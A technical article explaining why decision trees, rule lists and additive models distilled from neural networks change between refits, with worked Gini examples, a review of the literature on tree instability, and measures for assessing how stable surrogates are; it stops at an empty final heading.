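# Statistical instability of decision trees, rule lists and additive models distilled from neural networks

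## How a simple model is fitted to a network, and what can change between fits

Model distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. It was originally used for speed, since a small model can give predictions similar to a large one's with less computation. Researchers also use it to explain neural networks. A network computes its predictions from thousands or millions of numerical weights, which nobody can read as reasons for a prediction, whereas a decision tree with a dozen tests fits on one page. If the tree's predictions nearly match the network's, an analyst can study the tree instead. The network is called the teacher, and the tree is called the surrogate (or "student" or "mimic" in many papers).

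The tree depends on more than the network. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, pointed out that two runs on one teacher, with different random inputs, can give trees that split on different features. The journal version, *Approximation trees*, reports that common methods of tree distillation fail to reproduce a single explanation. In nearly all the experiments behind that finding, the teacher is a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random portions of the data. One small experiment uses a neural network with five hidden units, trained on breast cancer data. Repeating an ordinary procedure 100 times on that network gave more than one distinct tree, though the trees varied slightly less than with a forest as teacher. The paper attributes this difference to the network's outputs, which mostly lay close to 0 or 1.

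### The procedure

An analyst first trains a network on real data, such as the ages, cholesterol readings and diagnoses of 500 patients. She then draws ages and cholesterol readings for invented patients and records the network's output for each, such as a 0.83 probability of heart disease. Finally, she fits a simple model to the invented patients and the recorded outputs, without using the real diagnoses, and reports it as an explanation of the network.

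The pseudo-sample is the set of input-output pairs (Xᵢ, F(Xᵢ)), where F is the teacher, X₁, …, Xₙ are the drawn inputs, and the analyst chooses n. A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so all the randomness in a pseudo-sample comes from the draw of the inputs. Real diagnoses, by contrast, are noisy because two patients with identical readings may differ in health.

There are several ways to choose the inputs that the network labels. Zhou and colleagues perturb real rows, adding Gaussian noise to numerical features and occasionally moving a categorical feature to a neighbouring category. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) uses no synthetic inputs. Its networks label either the training inputs, with the true labels discarded, or new unlabelled data. The choice matters because fidelity,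 the agreement between surrogate and teacher, is always measured over some distribution of inputs. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, thought uniform sampling reasonable for an analyst who wants equal fidelity across the whole input space, but he preferred to sample where real cases lie because a concise tree often cannot match a network everywhere.

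### Trees, rule lists and additive models

A decision tree sends each input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. A small tree for the heart example might first test whether cholesterol exceeds 200. Patients at or below 200 land in a leaf marked "healthy". The rest go on to a second test, whether age exceeds 50, with a leaf for each outcome. Each test, called a split, uses a feature j and a threshold c to separate inputs with Xⱼ > c from the rest.

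To choose a split, the fitting algorithm scores the candidates on the pseudo-sample and keeps the best. For classification a common score is the Gini index,

g = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of class k among the points in a node. The index is 0 when all the points belong to one class, and with two classes it never exceeds 0.5. Suppose the network labels ten invented patients, five as diseased and five as healthy, so that the index at the root is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. A split at age 50 gives two groups of five, each with four patients of one class and one of the other, and an index of 0.32 in both. A split at cholesterol 200 gives a group of four healthy patients (index 0) and a group of six, five of them diseased (index 0.28). Weighted by group size, the cholesterol split scores 0.17 against 0.32 for age, and the algorithm takes it. Zhou and colleagues use the teacher's class probabilities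 in place of hard labels, so that pₖ becomes an average probability.

When the output is a number, squared error can serve the same purpose. Each leaf predicts the mean of the outputs that fall in it, and the score is the sum of squared distances from those means. If the network gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 for patients aged 30, 40, 60 and 70, the sum is 0.5 with no split, 0.29 after a split at 35 and 0.01 after a split at 50. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each half and never revisits an earlier choice, so computer scientists call it greedy.

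A rule list is a chain of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the prediction. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022), which uses random forests as teachers, gives an example from mammography. If the lesion has an ill-defined margin and the patient is at least 60, the risk of malignancy is 90.20%. Otherwise, if the lesion has an irregular shape, the risk is 82.46%. Otherwise, if it has a spiculated (spiky) margin, the risk is 44.83%. If none of these rules applies, the risk is 5.74%. A 70-year-old whose lesion has both an ill-defined margin and an irregular shape gets 90.20%, because the first rule applies and the second is never checked. This is a falling rule list, in which the risk can never rise from one rule to the next.

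An additive model is a sum of curves, one for each feature:

F̂(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

The curve hᵢ is the shape function of feature i. With a constant h₀ of 0.3, a patient whose age contributes +0.4 and whose cholesterol contributes −0.1 gets a score of 0.6. Tan and colleagues fit such curves to networks with two hidden layers of 512 units each by minimising the mean squared difference between F and F̂. For classification, they fit the curves to the network's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities. Suppose cholesterol raises the network's estimate only in older patients. A sum of separate curves cannot reproduce that effect, so the surrogate includes only the best additive approximation of it. Terms for pairs or triples of features would capture more of the effect, but they are harder to plot and read.

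Trees and rule lists change in jumps between fits, when one feature takes another's place. Shape functions can shift by small amounts.

### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented an early and complete example of the procedure. Their algorithm, TREPAN, addresses the shortage of data at deeper nodes in ordinary tree growing. If there are 300 patients at the root, perhaps 20 reach a node four levels down, and the split there is chosen using only those 20. A trained network removes this shortage because it can label any input.

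1. The network labels its own training examples, and these labels replace the true ones.
2. At each node, TREPAN collects the training examples that satisfy every test on the path from the root. If there are fewer than a set minimum (1,000 in the experiments), it generates further inputs that satisfy the same tests, and the network labels those too. A node that 150 training examples reach gets 850 queries.
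3. TREPAN picks the best single-feature split and then tries to extend it to an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of: cholesterol above 200, age above 50, abnormal electrocardiogram". The score is a measure based on entropy instead of the Gini index.
4. It next expands the node with the largest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the node. A node with reach 0.4 and fidelity 0.8 scores 0.08 and goes ahead of one with reach 0.1 and fidelity 0.5, which scores 0.05.
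5. A node becomes a leaf once TREPAN is statistically confident that almost all inputs there belong to one class. The whole tree stops at a size limit, 15 internal nodes in the experiments.

TREPAN generates an input by drawing each feature separately, using frequency counts for categorical features and a smoothed density for numeric ones. This ignores correlations between features, so some generated patients are implausible. The version in Craven's thesis recovers part of the dependence by re-estimating the distributions at nodes where a statistical test detects a difference from those higher in the tree.

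On four data sets, the TREPAN trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. On heart disease, the networks classified 84.5% of test patients correctly and the TREPAN trees 81.8%, against 71.0% for C4.5, a standard tree algorithm trained on the real labels. Craven and Shavlik judged the trees by accuracy, fidelity and size. They did not test whether running TREPAN again on the same network produced the same tree, and it may produce a different one because the queries are random. TREPAN also uses the same minimum of 1,000 points whether the best split beats its nearest rival easily or narrowly.

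In his thesis, Craven discussed a related problem. He described earlier work that sped up learning by estimating how much data an algorithm needs before it can be confident that one split is better than the alternatives, and he named its use in TREPAN as a topic for future research.

### What can differ between two fits

Four inputs to the procedure can change when an analyst repeats it.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Name of the variation |
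|---|---|---|
| The pseudo-sample | The network and the fitting seed | Pseudo-sampling variance |
| The fitting seed (random choices inside the surrogate's algorithm) | The network and the pseudo-sample | Fitting-seed variance |
| The network's seed (for instance, its initial weights) | The network's training data | Teacher variance |
| The network's training data | The network's design and training method | Teacher variance |

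A greedy tree algorithm that scores every candidate split makes almost no random choices, so the fitting seed should matter little. The seed can matter more for surrogates found by random search. Zhou and colleagues (2022) find falling rule lists with a random sampler, which they say often settles in one region of the possible lists and misses others. But they draw a new pseudo-sample in every repetition, so their experiments don't measure the effect of the seed alone.

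Retraining a network can also change its predictions. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) compares repeated trainings of networks and logistic regressions on simulated data and a clinical data set. Predictions for the same individual varied more across the networks than across the regressions, both when the training data changed and when only the random seed did. With resampled training data, the variation shrank as the training set grew from 500 to 5,000 cases. The paper's comparison does not include surrogates, but a surrogate of a retrained network has different outputs to match, so its structure may well change too.

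The training data also affect the surrogate in a second way. Zhou and colleagues perturb real rows to make their pseudo-samples and take their candidate thresholds from real rows. Retraining the network on new patients while keeping the old rows for these steps is therefore a different experiment from replacing the patients throughout, and an analyst who wants to separate the sources of instability needs to report which one she ran.

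### Why the pseudo-sample is a special case

The teacher can label as many pseudo-samples as computing resources allow, so the sampling error they introduce can be reduced without collecting more real cases. In their 2022 paper, Zhou and colleagues call this part of the variation Monte Carlo variability and distinguish it from uncertainty in the teacher, which only more training data can reduce. In their 2018 paper, they used a random forest trained on 836 depression questionnaires and allowed up to 500,000 pseudo-sample points for a single split.

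The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If half the inputs in a node belong to the diseased class, the estimated share has a standard error of about 0.016 with 1,000 points and 0.0016 with 100,000. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) states that, under mild assumptions, a tree grown by its method converges to the exact greedy tree as the generated data increase. The exact greedy tree is the one the greedy algorithm would choose if it had no sampling error. A companion paper, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), applies the approach to a random forest that predicts diabetes risk and to a learned controller that balances a pole on a cart. The exact tree depends on the distribution of the inputs, so two analysts who sample from different distributions may converge on different trees, however many points they use.

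An analyst could also reuse the same training inputs each time. Her surrogate would then stay the same, apart from any effect of the fitting seed, but a different sample of patients might have given a different tree. *Approximation trees* tests this on two synthetic problems. It gives the formula behind the data but not the type of teacher. The test resampled 1,000 points 100 times. In one arm, it fitted an ordinary tree to the resampled points. In the other, it smoothed the sample by generating new points around them and used the paper's own stabilised algorithm. The second arm gave much more stable trees, which also matched the teacher better. The paper credits the smoothing, but the arms also used different algorithms, so the test cannot show how much of the gain came from smoothing.

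### Replacing the network or explaining it

How much harm an unstable structure does depends on what the tree is used for. The depression questionnaire in the 2018 study has 88 questions. Zhou and colleagues distilled their forest into a tree that needs at most five answers from each patient and keeps 90% consistency with the forest. If a clinic uses that tree to screen patients, a patient's path through it accurately shows how the decision was made. Chance may have determined which of two equally good questions came third, but that does little harm, and Zhou and colleagues accept such a tree as an explanation of its own predictions.

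They also distilled a random forest that predicts reoffending from nine features of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to give investigators a tree they could check for explicit racial bias. If race appeared in the tree from one pseudo-sample but not in the tree from the next, and both trees matched the forest equally well, two auditors who each saw only one tree would disagree about whether the forest relies on race. For this second use, where the tree is evidence about the forest, Zhou and colleagues require that the explanation be reproducible.

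## Why greedy tree growing turns small data changes into different trees

Two auditors can get different trees from the same network because a greedy algorithm chooses each split by comparing scores estimated from a sample. With 1,000 invented patients and ten numerical features, there are nearly 10,000 candidate splits at the root. Each has a true score, which an unlimited sample would give, and an estimated score somewhat above or below it.

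Sampling error in the split scores does no harm when one candidate is far ahead, but it can decide the choice when the difference between two candidates' true scores is small compared with the error. Suppose the estimated lead of the better split is roughly normally distributed around its true value, with standard error s. With a true lead of 2s, the worse split wins in about 2% of samples. With a true lead of 0.5s, it wins in about 31%, and with no true lead, each split wins in half. A near-tie between age and cholesterol can change which feature an auditor finds at the top of the tree, while one between thresholds at age 50 and age 51 hardly matters, because both send almost all patients the same way.

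### A worked example

Suppose a network predicts heart disease exactly when a patient has an abnormal electrocardiogram (ECG) and at least one of two risk factors, age over 50 and cholesterol above 200. An analyst draws a sample of 1,000 patients. Age and cholesterol are correlated, so 800 of the patients have both risk factors or neither. A second sample is the same except that two younger patients with high cholesterol replace two older patients with low cholesterol. All four have abnormal ECGs.

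| Over 50 | Cholesterol above 200 | Sample 1: abnormal / normal ECG | Sample 2: abnormal / normal ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 320 / 80 | 320 / 80 |
| Yes | No | 81 / 20 | 79 / 20 |
| No | Yes | 79 / 20 | 81 / 20 |
| No | No | 320 / 80 | 320 / 80 |

The network labels 480 of the 1,000 patients in each sample as diseased, so the Gini index at the root is 0.499. In sample 1, a split on age gives 501 older patients, 401 of them diseased, and 499 younger patients, 79 of them diseased. This lowers the weighted index to 0.293, a gain of 0.206. Splitting on cholesterol gains 0.203, and splitting on the ECG gains only 0.115, so the greedy algorithm chooses age. In sample 2, the figures for age and cholesterol are swapped, so it chooses cholesterol.

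With a limit of two levels, the algorithm grows these trees:

- **Sample 1.** The root tests age. Patients over 50 go on to the ECG test, and the tree predicts disease if the ECG is abnormal. Younger patients go on to the cholesterol test, and the tree predicts disease if cholesterol is above 200.
- **Sample 2.** The root tests cholesterol. Patients above 200 go on to the ECG test. Patients at or below 200 go on to the age test, and the tree predicts disease if they are over 50.

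Each tree matches the network on 980 of the 1,000 patients, and the two trees disagree only on the 40 patients who have a normal ECG and exactly one of the two risk factors. Yet a reader would wrongly conclude from the first tree that the ECG matters to the network only in older patients, and from the second that it matters only in patients with high cholesterol.

A change of two patients is also tiny compared with random sampling variation. In fresh samples of 1,000, the numbers of patients in the two middle rows of the table would typically differ by about a dozen. Since the network treats the two risk factors alike and they are equally common, the root would split on age in about half of the samples and on cholesterol in the other half.

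### Correlated features

Correlated features can nearly tie even when the network treats them very differently. Suppose the network uses cholesterol and ignores age, but age tracks cholesterol with correlation r. If each feature splits the patients into equal halves, the Gini gain of a split is (p₁ − p₀)²/2, where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of diseased patients on its two sides. The difference p₁ − p₀ is r times as large for age as for cholesterol, so age's gain is r² times as large. At a correlation of 0.6, age has 36% of cholesterol's gain, which is too little for a near-tie. At 0.9 it has 81%, and at 0.99 it has 98%. The tree can then split on age in some samples even though the network never uses it, provided that other features also affect the output, so that the cholesterol split isn't perfect.

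The same correlation also limits how much a swap changes predictions. If age and cholesterol have correlation r, the two splits send a fraction (1 − r)/2 of patients to different sides, which is 20% at a correlation of 0.6 but only 0.5% at 0.99. So the swaps that are hardest to prevent are often also the hardest to detect by measuring fidelity.

### All-or-nothing choices

A small change in scores can change the tree so much because the algorithm must choose either age or cholesterol and can't weight them 51% to 49%. Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, called a fitting procedure unstable if small changes in the data can cause large changes in the resulting models. His main examples come from linear regression. Subset selection keeps the features with the largest coefficients and drops the rest, whereas ridge regression shrinks all the coefficients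 smoothly. In the simplest case he analyses, subset selection with a cutoff of 1 leaves a coefficient of 1.01 unchanged but sets one of 0.99 to zero. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 halves both, to 0.505 and 0.495.

In one simulation, Breiman left out each of 60 cases in turn and selected six features each time. The 60 models fitted the data about equally well, but their distances from the true model were spread about ten times as widely as their fits. He listed CART, the standard greedy tree algorithm, as unstable, along with neural networks.

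Breiman's remedy was to add random noise to the responses, refit many times and average the results. In another simulation he measured how much accuracy is lost by choosing a model's size from limited data. This loss averaged 10.5 for subset selection, 4.9 after stabilisation and 3.6 for ridge regression. But an average of six-feature models usually contains many more than six features, and he conceded that stabilised predictors lack simplicity, which is a serious drawback for someone who wants to read the model. He knew of no stable version of CART and listed finding a more stable single tree as a research question.

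*Analyzing Bagging* (Bühlmann and Yu, 2002) explains how hard thresholds produce variance. Bagging, introduced by Breiman (1994) in *Bagging Predictors*, fits a model to each of many random resamples of the data and averages the models' predictions. Bühlmann and Yu call a prediction stable if it approaches a fixed value as the sample grows. An unstable prediction can still differ from one sample to another, no matter how large the samples are.

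Their basic example is an indicator that equals 1 if the mean of n observations is at most x, and 0 otherwise. Put the cutoff close to the true mean μ, at x = μ + cσ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one observation. For large n the indicator equals 1 with probability Φ(c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its variance is

Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c)).

At c = 0, the indicator's variance is 1/4 however large n becomes, because the indicator is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 even as the mean gets more precise. Bagging replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth slope. At c = 0, the averaged indicator is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, a third of the original.

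The choice of a root feature has the same form, because the algorithm checks whether the estimated lead of age over cholesterol is above zero. If the two features are exactly tied, the choice is a coin toss at any sample size. Bühlmann and Yu's theorem for trees assumes a single best feature to split on and describes how far the estimated cutoff on that feature strays. They tested one-split trees on data from a straight line plus noise, measuring the mean squared deviation from the tree's average prediction. Bagging cut this deviation from 0.076 to 0.033 with 100 points, and from 0.244 to 0.172 with ten. The ten-point result is relevant to ordinary trees because a deep node may hold only that many points.

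They also analysed a model whose predictions change slope at an estimated point instead of jumping. Its predictions are stable even near that point, and averaging barely improves them. This suggests that the tree's instability comes from the step in its predictions at the cutoff, rather than from estimating the cutoff alone.

### How a change spreads downwards

In the worked example, the swap at the root also changed the tests below it. The older patients in sample 1 and the high-cholesterol patients in sample 2 each number about 500, but only 400 patients are in both groups, so the algorithm searches different data for its next split. Shifting the root threshold has a weaker version of this effect. Moving it from 50 to 52, for example, sends everyone aged 51 or 52 to the other child node.

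Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, describe this as variance propagation along dependency chains. They study distillation with a fixed teacher, where only the pseudo-sample is random. Each node has a sampling region, the part of the input space that satisfies all the tests above it. In their diagram, the second split depends on the region left by the first, and the fourth depends on the region left by the second, so random variation in the first cutoff affects both later splits. They argue that the variance grows rapidly with depth, so a small change in the root cutoff may lead to a different feature being chosen further down. They infer this growth from the structure of the algorithm and do not measure it.

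The more splits a tree has, the less likely it is to reappear whole in a refit, even if each split is equally stable. Suppose that each split has a 95% chance of reappearing when everything above it has reappeared, independently of the other branches. A tree with seven splits then reappears whole in about 70% of refits, and a tree with 15 splits in about 46%. Bühlmann and Yu conclude that predictions are also less stable in large trees than in small ones, because every cutoff has a band of inputs around it where predictions are unstable.

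### Splits near the edge of the range

When no candidate has any real advantage, one might expect the winning cutoff to fall anywhere in the feature's range. In fact it tends to fall near the ends. The 1984 book that introduced CART already described this end-cut preference, and Cattaneo, Klusowski and Tian (2022), in *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning*, measured its strength. They assume one feature and responses that equal a constant plus noise, with no teacher model involved. Let î be the number of points to the left of the chosen cutoff. For any a and b with 0 < a < b < 1, the probability that î lies between nᵃ and nᵇ is, in large samples, at least

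(b − a)/e,

and the same holds for the right-hand end. Taking a close to 0 and b = 1/2, and adding both ends, gives at least 1/e, or about 37%. With 10,000 points this means a chance of roughly 37% or more that one child node gets at most 100 of them. The authors conjecture that the true limit is (b − a)/2 at each end, which would raise the figure to 50%.

Neighbouring cutoffs in the middle of the range split the data into almost the same two groups. The scores of cutoffs with 5,000 and 5,100 points on their left therefore rise and fall together, so the two cutoffs give little more than one chance at a high score. Cutoffs with 10 and 110 points on their left have very different left-hand groups, so they give nearly two separate chances. Most of the separate chances are near the ends of the range, so the highest score is there too.

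Such a split uses one of the tree's tests to separate a few points from the rest, and a new sample may put it at the other end of the feature's range or on another feature. This barely affects average accuracy. Cattaneo and his co-authors show that a tree's error averaged over all inputs can shrink at nearly the best possible rate while its error at some inputs does not shrink at all.

*Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu, 2025) extends the analysis to trees that estimate how a treatment's effect differs between patients. Choosing the splits on one half of the data and estimating the effects on the other half does not solve the problem. A minimum node size can reduce the variance, but it also rules out some splits that may suit the data. The paper also cites Ishwaran's defence of edge splits: when a split is bad, dividing the data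 unevenly keeps most of it together, so the tree can recover further down.

### What changes when a network supplies the labels

Breiman, Bühlmann and Yu, and Cattaneo et al. all study noisy responses. A network's labels have no noise, which removes one source of variation. If the network's output is constant throughout a node, there is no noise to fit and every candidate split has a gain of exactly zero.

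The draw of the inputs remains. When the algorithm evaluates a split on feature j, the network's output has two parts,

F(X) = mⱼ(Xⱼ) + Rⱼ,

where mⱼ is the average output at a given value of feature j, and Rⱼ is the remainder, which depends on the other features as well. For a split on feature j, Rⱼ acts much like label noise. Among the older patients in the worked example about 80% are diseased. The ECG determines exactly which ones, but a split on age cannot use that information, and the share varies from sample to sample.

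A checkerboard function consists entirely of this remainder. Its output is +1 if two features are both above or both below 0.5, and −1 otherwise. If the features are independent and uniform, neither one alone carries any information about the output. Cattaneo and colleagues use this function, with noise added, to show that pruning a tree can't repair a bad first split. Their theorem also applies without the noise. In a search along one feature, the other feature is equally likely to be above or below 0.5, so the labels are a series of fair coin tosses, which satisfies the theorem's conditions. A tree distilled from a network that had learned a checkerboard could therefore have an edge split at its root, even though the network's labels are free of noise.

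Lu and Lee prove that a split chosen on a pseudo-sample converges to the best split if there is only one best split and the inputs are uniform. The proofs in their earlier preprint, *Distillation Decision Tree* (2022), replace the teacher with its average over all features but one. This leaves out Rⱼ, so the proofs do not cover all the variation in an actual pseudo-sample.

If two splits are equally good, the chosen split may keep switching between them as the sample grows, which Lu and Lee call split oscillation. Chance can also decide the split when the scores differ by less than the sampling error, so the problem is not limited to exact ties, which Lu and Lee say almost never occur on real data. They also consider the switching harmless because either split would be reasonable. That holds for an analyst who wants good predictions, but not for an auditor who reads the tree as evidence about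 the network. Zhou and colleagues' small breast cancer network yielded more than one tree, so noise-free labels do not guarantee a single tree.

### Would an optimal tree avoid the problem?

Optimal tree methods search for the whole tree with the best total score, whereas a greedy algorithm fixes the root first. Searching for the whole tree removes one cause of instability, because the root no longer depends on small differences in immediate gain between candidate splits.

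In the worked example, if the tree may have three levels, the smallest tree that reproduces the network exactly tests the ECG first and then age and cholesterol, in either order. An optimal method that prefers fewer tests would put the ECG at the root in both samples, whereas the greedy algorithm would still start with age or cholesterol. But if the tree may have only two levels, the two greedy trees are also the two best trees, with 20 errors each. In a fresh sample, each would have about 20 errors, give or take four or five, and the optimal method would return whichever tree had fewer, so its result could still change from one sample to the next.

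The published comparisons suggest that global optimisation does not remove the instability, though none of them uses a neural network as teacher. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) notes that globally optimised trees could in theory be more stable, since they may include splits that are not the best locally. In its experiments, perturbing the training data harmed optimal and greedy trees in similar ways. The experiments measured accuracy on new cases, so they do not show how often the splits changed. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) states that optimal trees are more stable than greedy ones, especially when combined with feature selection, but are still unstable.

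Finding an optimal tree is also computationally hard. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. According to *Harnessing the Power of Choices in Decision Tree Learning* (2023), optimal methods could handle many real data sets with hundreds of rows and features, at a depth of at most five. These limits are awkward for distillation, because the obvious way to reduce sampling error is to have the network label many thousands of inputs.

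More inputs do not necessarily make a greedy tree optimal. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) tested and rejected the hypothesis that greedy and optimal methods converge in accuracy as data accumulate, using synthetic data generated from trees of depth three. A very large pseudo-sample can make the greedy algorithm return the same tree every time, but a better tree of the same size may exist.

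## Measuring how much surrogates differ across refits

To find out how stable a surrogate is, an analyst refits it many times and compares the results. Keeping the network fixed isolates pseudo-sampling variance. The choice of difference measure matters because two trees can look identical on one measure and unrelated on another. Most of the measures below come from research on trees fitted directly to real data, with no teacher, but they require only the finished trees, so they work for surrogates too.

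### Counting identical structures

The simplest measure is the share of refits that produce the most common structure. Zhou and colleagues (2022) count two trees as the same if they use the same feature at every split, even if the thresholds differ. Their teacher was a random forest trained on mammography data. With 100 pseudo-samples of 1,000 points each and trees of depth three, the most common structure appeared in 44% of refits, and the next three in 20%, 18% and 9%. On a breast cancer data set with 30 continuous features, the most common structure appeared in only 11%.

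The chance that two analysts get the same tree structure is lower than the share of refits that produce the most common one. If structure s appears with probability pₛ, two independent refits match with probability Σₛ pₛ², which is about 0.27 for the mammography trees.

Entropy summarises the whole distribution of structures:

H = −Σₛ pₛ log₂ pₛ

The entropy of the structures across refits is 0 if every refit gives the same structure and 1 bit if two structures each appear half the time. If one structure appears in half of the refits and 50 others appear in 1% each, the most common structure's share is still 50%, but the entropy is 3.8 bits. Zhou and colleagues use entropy to compare tree depths and sample sizes. With 100 refits, the entropy can't exceed 6.6 bits, so it understates the variety when thousands of structures are possible.

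Both measures ignore how much the structures differ. The 44% tree and the 20% tree differ in one test out of seven, which is for ages 30 to 45 in one tree and 45 to 60 in the other. The 18% tree sorts patients into the same eight groups as the 44% tree. The 44% tree tests whether the lesion's shape is irregular and then whether its margin is circumscribed, while the 18% tree runs these two tests in the reverse order. Both then use the same third test for each pair of results. The 20% and 9% trees are related in the same way. Merging the equivalent trees raises the most common share from 44% to 62%, and the chance of a match from 27% to about 47%.

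### Features and cut points

Lu and Lee measure stability one split at a time, for a fixed teacher. The first level is the probability that the node splits on each feature, and the second is the distribution of the cut point given the feature. They estimate both by simulation because the exact distributions are hard to derive. If 70 of 100 refits split the root on age and 30 on cholesterol, and the age cut points have a standard deviation of two years, then the age cut point is fairly stable but the choice of feature is not.

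A standard deviation doesn't show whether cut points form two clusters. If half of the age cut points are at 40 and half at 60, their mean is 50, where no tree splits. Splits are also harder to compare further down the tree, because two nodes in the same position handle the same inputs only if the tests above them match. If 70 refits share a root split and 60% of those share the next split, only 42 remain for comparing the split below it.

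*A Toolkit for Stability Assessment of Tree-Based Learners* (Philipp, Zeileis and Strobl, 2016) pools the splits from all positions in the tree. The toolkit refits the tree on resampled data. It reports the share of trees that use each feature and the average number of times a tree uses it, and plots all the feature's cut points. The paper demonstrates the toolkit on data about which Titanic passengers survived, with 500 bootstrap samples (drawn from the data with replacement) and no teacher model.

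The tree from the original data splits first on fare, and the tree from one bootstrap sample splits first on gender. The two trees look very different but share many splits. All 500 refitted trees used gender and passenger class, 99% used age, 92% used fare and 79% used the number of siblings and spouses aboard. The original tree did not use the port of embarkation, but 56% of the refits did, perhaps as a stand-in for class. The cut points for age were scattered over its whole range, so a reader can trust that age matters but can't rely much on a particular threshold.

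Cut points can scatter across refits because of the shape of the relationship being fitted. Philipp and colleagues simulated 500 noisy observations from a straight line and from a step at 0.5. The cut points for the line spread over almost the whole range, while most refits on the step recovered 0.5. A tree has to approximate a smooth curve with several steps, and many positions for those steps fit nearly as well. Scattered cut points for a feature in a surrogate may therefore mean that the network responds smoothly to that feature.

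Philipp and colleagues warn that the results are hard to interpret for very large trees, that the toolkit does not assess predictions, and that resampling only imitates drawing a new sample from the population. The last limit matters less in distillation, because an analyst can draw new inputs and have the network label them. The tools are part of the R package *stablelearner*, which Philipp, Strobl and colleagues (2025) updated in October. According to its overview page, *Stability Assessment of Statistical Learning Methods in R*, the package also has a general function that compares the results of any supervised learning method.

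### Overlap between rule sets

For rule lists, an analyst can count shared rules. The Dice-Sørensen index of two rule sets A and B is

2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where |A| is the number of rules in A. It runs from 0 for no shared rules to 1 for identical sets. Two of the falling rule lists that Zhou and colleagues distilled from their breast cancer forest have three rules each and share two of them, so their index is 4/6, or 0.67. The remaining rule requires a particular range of cell area and a particular range of cell radius in one list, and only the range of area in the other. The index gives no credit for this partial match. Nor would it match "age at least 60" with "age at least 61", unless the analyst groups ages into bins first.

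The index also does not account for the order of the rules. The mammography rule list shown earlier, which checks first for an ill-defined margin and then for an irregular shape, appeared in 21% of refits. Another 19% produced the same list with those two rules swapped. The index between the two lists is 1, but a patient to whom both rules apply gets her risk estimate from the margin rule in one list and the shape rule in the other.

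### Agreement in predictions

Semantic stability compares what the trees predict. Turney (1995), in *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, took up the problem after using decision trees to help process engineers find the causes of low yield in a factory. The engineers lost confidence in the trees when new batches of data gave radically different ones, even though the trees predicted well. He defines the agreement of two models f₁ and f₂ as

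P(f₁(X) = f₂(X)),

the probability that they assign a random input X to the same class. The stability of a learning method is the expected agreement between models trained on two independent samples. If two trees give the same label to 9,700 of 10,000 random inputs, their estimated agreement is 97%.

Turney prefers to draw the inputs uniformly from all combinations of feature values, rather than from the training distribution, to expose swaps between correlated features. For example, one tree might split only on age and another only on cholesterol, each at the midpoint of its feature. If the features are so closely correlated that 99% of real patients are above both midpoints or below both, the trees disagree only on the other 1%. On uniform inputs, where age and cholesterol are independent, the trees disagree on 50%. But uniform sampling produces implausible patients, on whom the network's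 own output may mean little. An analyst can report agreement on both distributions to show whether the trees differ only on unusual inputs.

Uninformative surrogates can also have high agreement. If two trees each label a random 5% of patients as diseased, they agree on 90.5% of patients by chance. A surrogate that predicts "healthy" for everyone is perfectly stable, so agreement needs to be read together with fidelity.

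Turney rejected measures based on a tree's written form because they depend on the representation and count logically equivalent trees as different. That is a good reason for an engineer who wants to know which concept the trees have learned. But an auditor also reads the tests in each tree, and the reasons for a patient's prediction can differ between two trees even when all their predictions match.

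### Agreement in regions

Dwyer and Holte (2007), in *Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning*, proposed region stability, a measure that compares both the tests and the predictions of two trees. Each leaf of a tree defines a region, described by the tests on the path to it. Region stability is the probability that a random input lands in regions of the two trees that have the same predicted class and the same set of tests, in any order.

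Their example uses C4.5 on lymphography data, again without a teacher. They trained one tree on 106 cases and another on the same cases plus one more. The second tree had nearly twice as many decision nodes, and the two trees shared only one region. If 5 of 100 inputs fell in that region, region stability would be 0.05. Region stability avoids a flaw in two older measures, which gave their lowest score whenever the roots differed, even if the trees matched elsewhere.

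In learning theory, "stability" instead refers to the expected change in a model's loss when one training case is removed. Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev (2019), in *Stability of Decision Trees and Logistic Regression*, derive a bound of 1/v on this change for a tree with v leaves, and conclude that deeper trees are more stable. They assume that removing a case affects only the leaf that contains it. But the lymphography trees show that one case can alter almost every path, so the bound is of little use for predicting whether a tree's structure will reappear.

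Exact thresholds rarely reappear in a new sample, so Dwyer and Holte allow a tolerance, set as a percentage of the feature's range. If ages run from 20 to 80, a tolerance of 5% treats cut points up to three years apart as equal. With no tolerance, moving the root cut from 50 to 52 can reduce region stability to zero, although few patients move to the other branch. Studies should therefore report the tolerance, and preferably give results for more than one, as Dwyer and Holte did with 0%, 5% and 10%.

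Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Region compatibility based stability assessment for decision trees*, compare the members of regions instead of their descriptions. In their version, two regions are equal if exactly the same cases in a data set D fall into them:

(1/|D|) Σᵢ |R₁ᵢ| · 1[some region of tree 2 equals R₁ᵢ],

where R₁ᵢ is the set of cases in region i of tree 1, and the indicator 1[…] is 1 if the statement holds and 0 otherwise. This solves the problem of different wordings for the same group, but it creates one for auditors. A region defined by race and a region defined by postcode would count as equal if they happened to contain the same people in D.

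### A distance between trees

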